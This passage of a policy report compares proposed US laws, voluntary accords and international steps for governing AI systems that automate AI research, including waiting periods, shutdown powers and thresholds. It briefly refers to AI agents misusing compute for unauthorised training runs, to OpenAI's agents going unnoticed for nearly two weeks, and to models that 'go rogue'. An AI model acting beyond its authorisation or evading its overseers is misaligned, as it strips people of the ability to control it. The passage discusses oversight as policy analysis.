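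Clymer and colleagues' *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* makes non-binding recommendations aimed more directly at research agents. Developers should understand how their systems are made and have tools that detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from automated research, and secure their software against theft by outsiders and by their own staff. Theft matters more once research is automated, because a thief who took the agents could start the same cycle of automated research elsewhere.

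### Federal bills and the White House Accord

Congress has several disclosure bills before it. IFP describes three that would apply to internal models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require a company to explain publicly how it reviews risk before using a model internally. It would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
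- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports on internal models with certain abilities. One is the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" the research, engineering or improvement of advanced AI.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would strengthen protection for employees who report security weaknesses, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

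The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to naming AI systems that build other AI systems, but it covers a model only if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted". Engineers prompt nearly all the agents that now edit training code or run experiments. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover an agent that doubled the pace of its research, because the agent was following instructions. Deleting "when unprompted" would make the rule cover automated research as well as surprising behaviour.

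On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by six companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

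The Accord had no dates until December, when the White House announced those listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

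None of these deadlines is specific to automated research, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. An auditor could still examine a research agent used only inside the company, if the company allows it. Whether the Accord covers such agents therefore depends on contracts that the companies negotiate with auditors they choose and pay.

### The letter and the thresholds

Some employees of AI companies want more than disclosure. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier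 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter asks for the option to slow down but doesn't specify when to use it. IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and suggests a more definite meaning. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or researching how to make further automation safer.

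A company that moved half its research chips to customers would still earn money from them, so this should be cheaper than leaving them idle. IFP also expects it to allow progress much faster than today's. IFP does not set the thresholds, which are the difficult part. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, to draft guidelines that include them, and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. IFP says that automation does not yet justify putting the approach into practice.

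IFP also opposes a law requiring companies to publish figures on the extent of automation, though it wants them to do so voluntarily. This would make the rest of its plan harder to carry out, because a government that cannot demand the figures would struggle to tell when a company had crossed a threshold, and the company would have a reason to stop publishing them as it got close.

### Amodei's waiting period

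Four months after the letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally. The government could block internal training and use, as well as commercial release.

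The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between the mundane ways companies have used AI for years, in chip code and data filtering, and a chain of models that build their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

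The growth model from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of how a wait would work. Suppose AI does all the research and $r=1$, so that software efficiency $A$ doubles at a steady rate. With a waiting period $w$, the agents at work today run on software from $w$ ago:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A(t-w).$$

Efficiency still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate $g$, which satisfies $g=c\,e^{-gw}$.

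| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 4.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 14 days | 22 days | 39 days |

At today's estimated pace, a 60-day wait makes each doubling take about a quarter longer. In a loop ten times as fast, it makes each doubling take nearly three times as long, because the software the agents are allowed to use falls further behind the newest. Amodei's comparison with a reactor's control rod is apt because the wait would do little while progress is slow and more as progress speeds up.

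The calculation assumes that every improvement has to wait, but Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could therefore release a series of slightly better models to its researchers without ever triggering the rule, unless the regulator counted their combined improvement.

### How much time would it buy?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, tested the proposal with a more detailed model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same model to a later milestone.

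| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
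| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Gould and Bostock say the effect is small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They conclude that the plan would not provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Their result depends on the same model as Lifland's estimates, so it does not independently support them. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

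Anthropic chose the 14-day wait and the six-week delay on its own. The main training run for its next model will start in January 2027, at least six weeks late, while more than 100 staff move to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but it barely changes the AI Futures Project's forecast because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

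The statistician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He quotes Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before applying a new frontier model to research on improving future models. He then supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most.

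Part of the purpose of a waiting period is to leave time for a check, so it should not be judged only by how long it postpones superintelligence. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days. A 90-day wait between generations would leave time for a study like that, but a 60-day wait would not, and in 14 days an evaluator could do little more than run standard tests. Anthropic's commitment also allows the new model to do safety research from the first day. Some of that research, such as work on how a weak model can supervise a strong one, could also make the next model more capable.

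Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer, and would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow research with old models as well as new ones. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's larger proposal, which is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Powers to stop a system, and bans

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and to preserve records after an incident (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

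Lieu's office presents the bill partly as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but also refers to cases where "a deployed AI model goes rogue". If "deployed" means released to customers, the bill would not cover unreleased research agents like those in that attack. If it includes internal use, the bill would let the government order a shutdown of such agents, a power that the EU's high-risk rules don't give authorities. Under those rules, the company decides when to stop the system, unless an authority intervenes under its general powers. A shutdown order would come too late for faults that agents had already passed to a successor, unless the order covered the successor too.

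Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who evaded the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

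The bill's status is unclear. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September 2026, but his office called it "forthcoming" that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that he had not released the full text, so it is safest to treat the bill as announced rather than introduced.

The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including closed loops inside a company. But the permanent ban depends on what a system can do, not on whether it builds other systems. A research agent that was better than every engineer at training models but mediocre at everything else might fall outside the ban, although the models it built might not. The pause would probably cover the agent, but it would also cover much harmless work.

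In March, Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. IFP objects that the ban would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the new chips for other problems. The ban would not affect the data centres where companies run their research agents now.

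### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules make different arguments. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

The charge is somewhat persuasive against licensing and compulsory audits, which a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford more easily than a start-up. It is much weaker against the waiting period, which applies to models that advance the frontier and so slows the leader most, giving the companies behind it time to catch up. Regulatory capture could still happen later if the companies that helped write the rules also supplied most of the experts who interpreted them.

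Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, proposed a more detailed alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, supervised by the government, would certify developers that opt in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, which is an advantage when tests go out of date within months.

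However, the incentive is weak for AI-building systems. If a company keeps a system for itself, no customers can misuse it, so protection from those lawsuits gives the company little reason to have it certified. Ball has since joined OpenAI, and Mowshowitz lists him among its staff who signed the employees' letter. The two positions are compatible, because the signatories ask the government to develop the tools, not to license anyone.

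Some lawmakers object less to regulation itself than to each state having its own rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would prohibit state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" (Rozen, 2026, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*). The ban would last three years and leave states free to regulate how people use AI (Tech Jack Solutions, *Bipartisan Bill Would Freeze State AI Development Rules for Three Years*).

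That division is hard to apply to AI-building systems, because using one is model development. A state rule on which decisions a research agent may take would regulate both the use of AI and the development of a model, and the companies would surely argue that the draft blocked it. The draft could also threaten parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the only binding American rules among these measures.

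### The case for stricter rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants governments to act before a federal regulator exists. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), backs the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, who urged countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware to verify whether others are keeping an agreement. He insists that new oversight must not include a "liability shield" for companies, a condition that would rule out the kind of exchange Ball proposed.

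Recent events support Brakel's view that companies cannot police themselves. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing, and the Accord would leave the company to hire its own auditor. The advice to limit "recursive self-improvement" is harder to follow, because a government would first have to define the term and would face all the difficulties of the company thresholds.

Lifland favors a strict approach because he does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If making it safe takes many years, a domestic slowdown is not enough, because America's lead over China is much shorter. He and his colleagues therefore want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei had already called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian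 states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement is mainly about how long safety research needs and whether China would agree to slow down, and nobody has strong evidence on either.

### Obstacles in American law

A rule that requires approval before a company trains or uses a model would face legal challenges in the United States, and an agency would need clear authority from Congress to impose it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies may not use vague statutes to settle questions of major economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Lieu's office complains that officials who wanted two Anthropic models taken offline had to rely on export rules, which suggests that the government currently has little direct authority.

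Free speech is another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before someone publishes. A company could use that argument against a licence to release model weights. It would be less convincing against a licence to run a research agent in-house, since the company would not be publishing anything. An American law may therefore be able to regulate in-house systems, which are the hardest for the EU's rules to reach, more easily than systems on sale.

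The agency would also have to defend its decisions in court, because courts can overturn a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", while Lifland considers contested judgements unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. If Lifland is right, a company whose model the government had blocked could often show that the evidence for blocking it was weak. A fixed waiting period would be easier to defend, because the agency would only have to show that the rule applied.

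The AI Futures Project believes that the government could, today and with almost no preparation, require American companies to control the pace of development. IFP agrees that domestic enforcement may need no new technology, since the threat of legal action could be enough. The government would still need a statute to enforce.

### Between countries

On 28 September 2026, a group of heads of state published a non-binding statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Brakel, they recognised for the first time that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone, and called for an international institution to govern it. For AI systems that build other AI systems, the main value of such an institution would be to prevent companies from moving research to the country with the weakest rules, which it could do only if the United States and China took part.

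China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, do not apply to organisations that develop and use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that used research agents only to train its next model would therefore have no duties under those measures until it offered that model to the public.

China may extend its rules to the development of AI systems. In November 2026, its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If the standards do cover the whole life cycle, they would apply to development, including work done by AI agents. China has not yet shown how it would treat a model that a company never releases.

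The two governments have taken a small step together with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. IFP suggests that they also use their talks to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. An agreement to slow down would also require each side to verify that the other's chips were not running secret research. IFP thinks the technology for this is not ready, and proposes test sites and a fully verifiable data centre to develop it.

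### How the measures compare with high-risk status

Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so even a modest American law can cover research that the EU's high-risk rules would not.

| Measure | Status | Reaches AI-building systems that are never sold? | Compared with the EU's high-risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Law; RAISE from 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes, at the largest developers | Clearer on internal models, but no assessment of each system before use |
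| White House Accord | Promise | If the company and its auditor include them | Quicker to start, but no fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | Regular reports on the risks of internal use |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Yes, if the ability appears unprompted | Names automated research, which Annex III does not |
| Thresholds and shifted resources | Proposal by IFP | Yes, if the thresholds cover them | Changes what companies spend chips on, but has no thresholds yet |
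| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposal; Anthropic is trying 14 days | Yes | A guaranteed gap between generations, which self-assessment does not provide |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Unclear | A government order to stop, but little checking beforehand |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced bill | Yes | Far stricter, and would halt much low-risk work |

High-risk status would cover routine supervision better than the American measures do. The AI Act's duties on logs, human oversight and accuracy would apply to a research agent from the start of its use, whether or not anyone expected a catastrophe. The American measures mostly apply to catastrophic risks or serious incidents, so a company could comply with them while its staff lost track of how its models were made.

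They also leave out small builders. A service that tunes credit models for a thousand lenders and repeats the same mistake in each one uses far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and no waiting period would apply to it. In the EU, an authority could at least find the mistake through the credit model's documentation.
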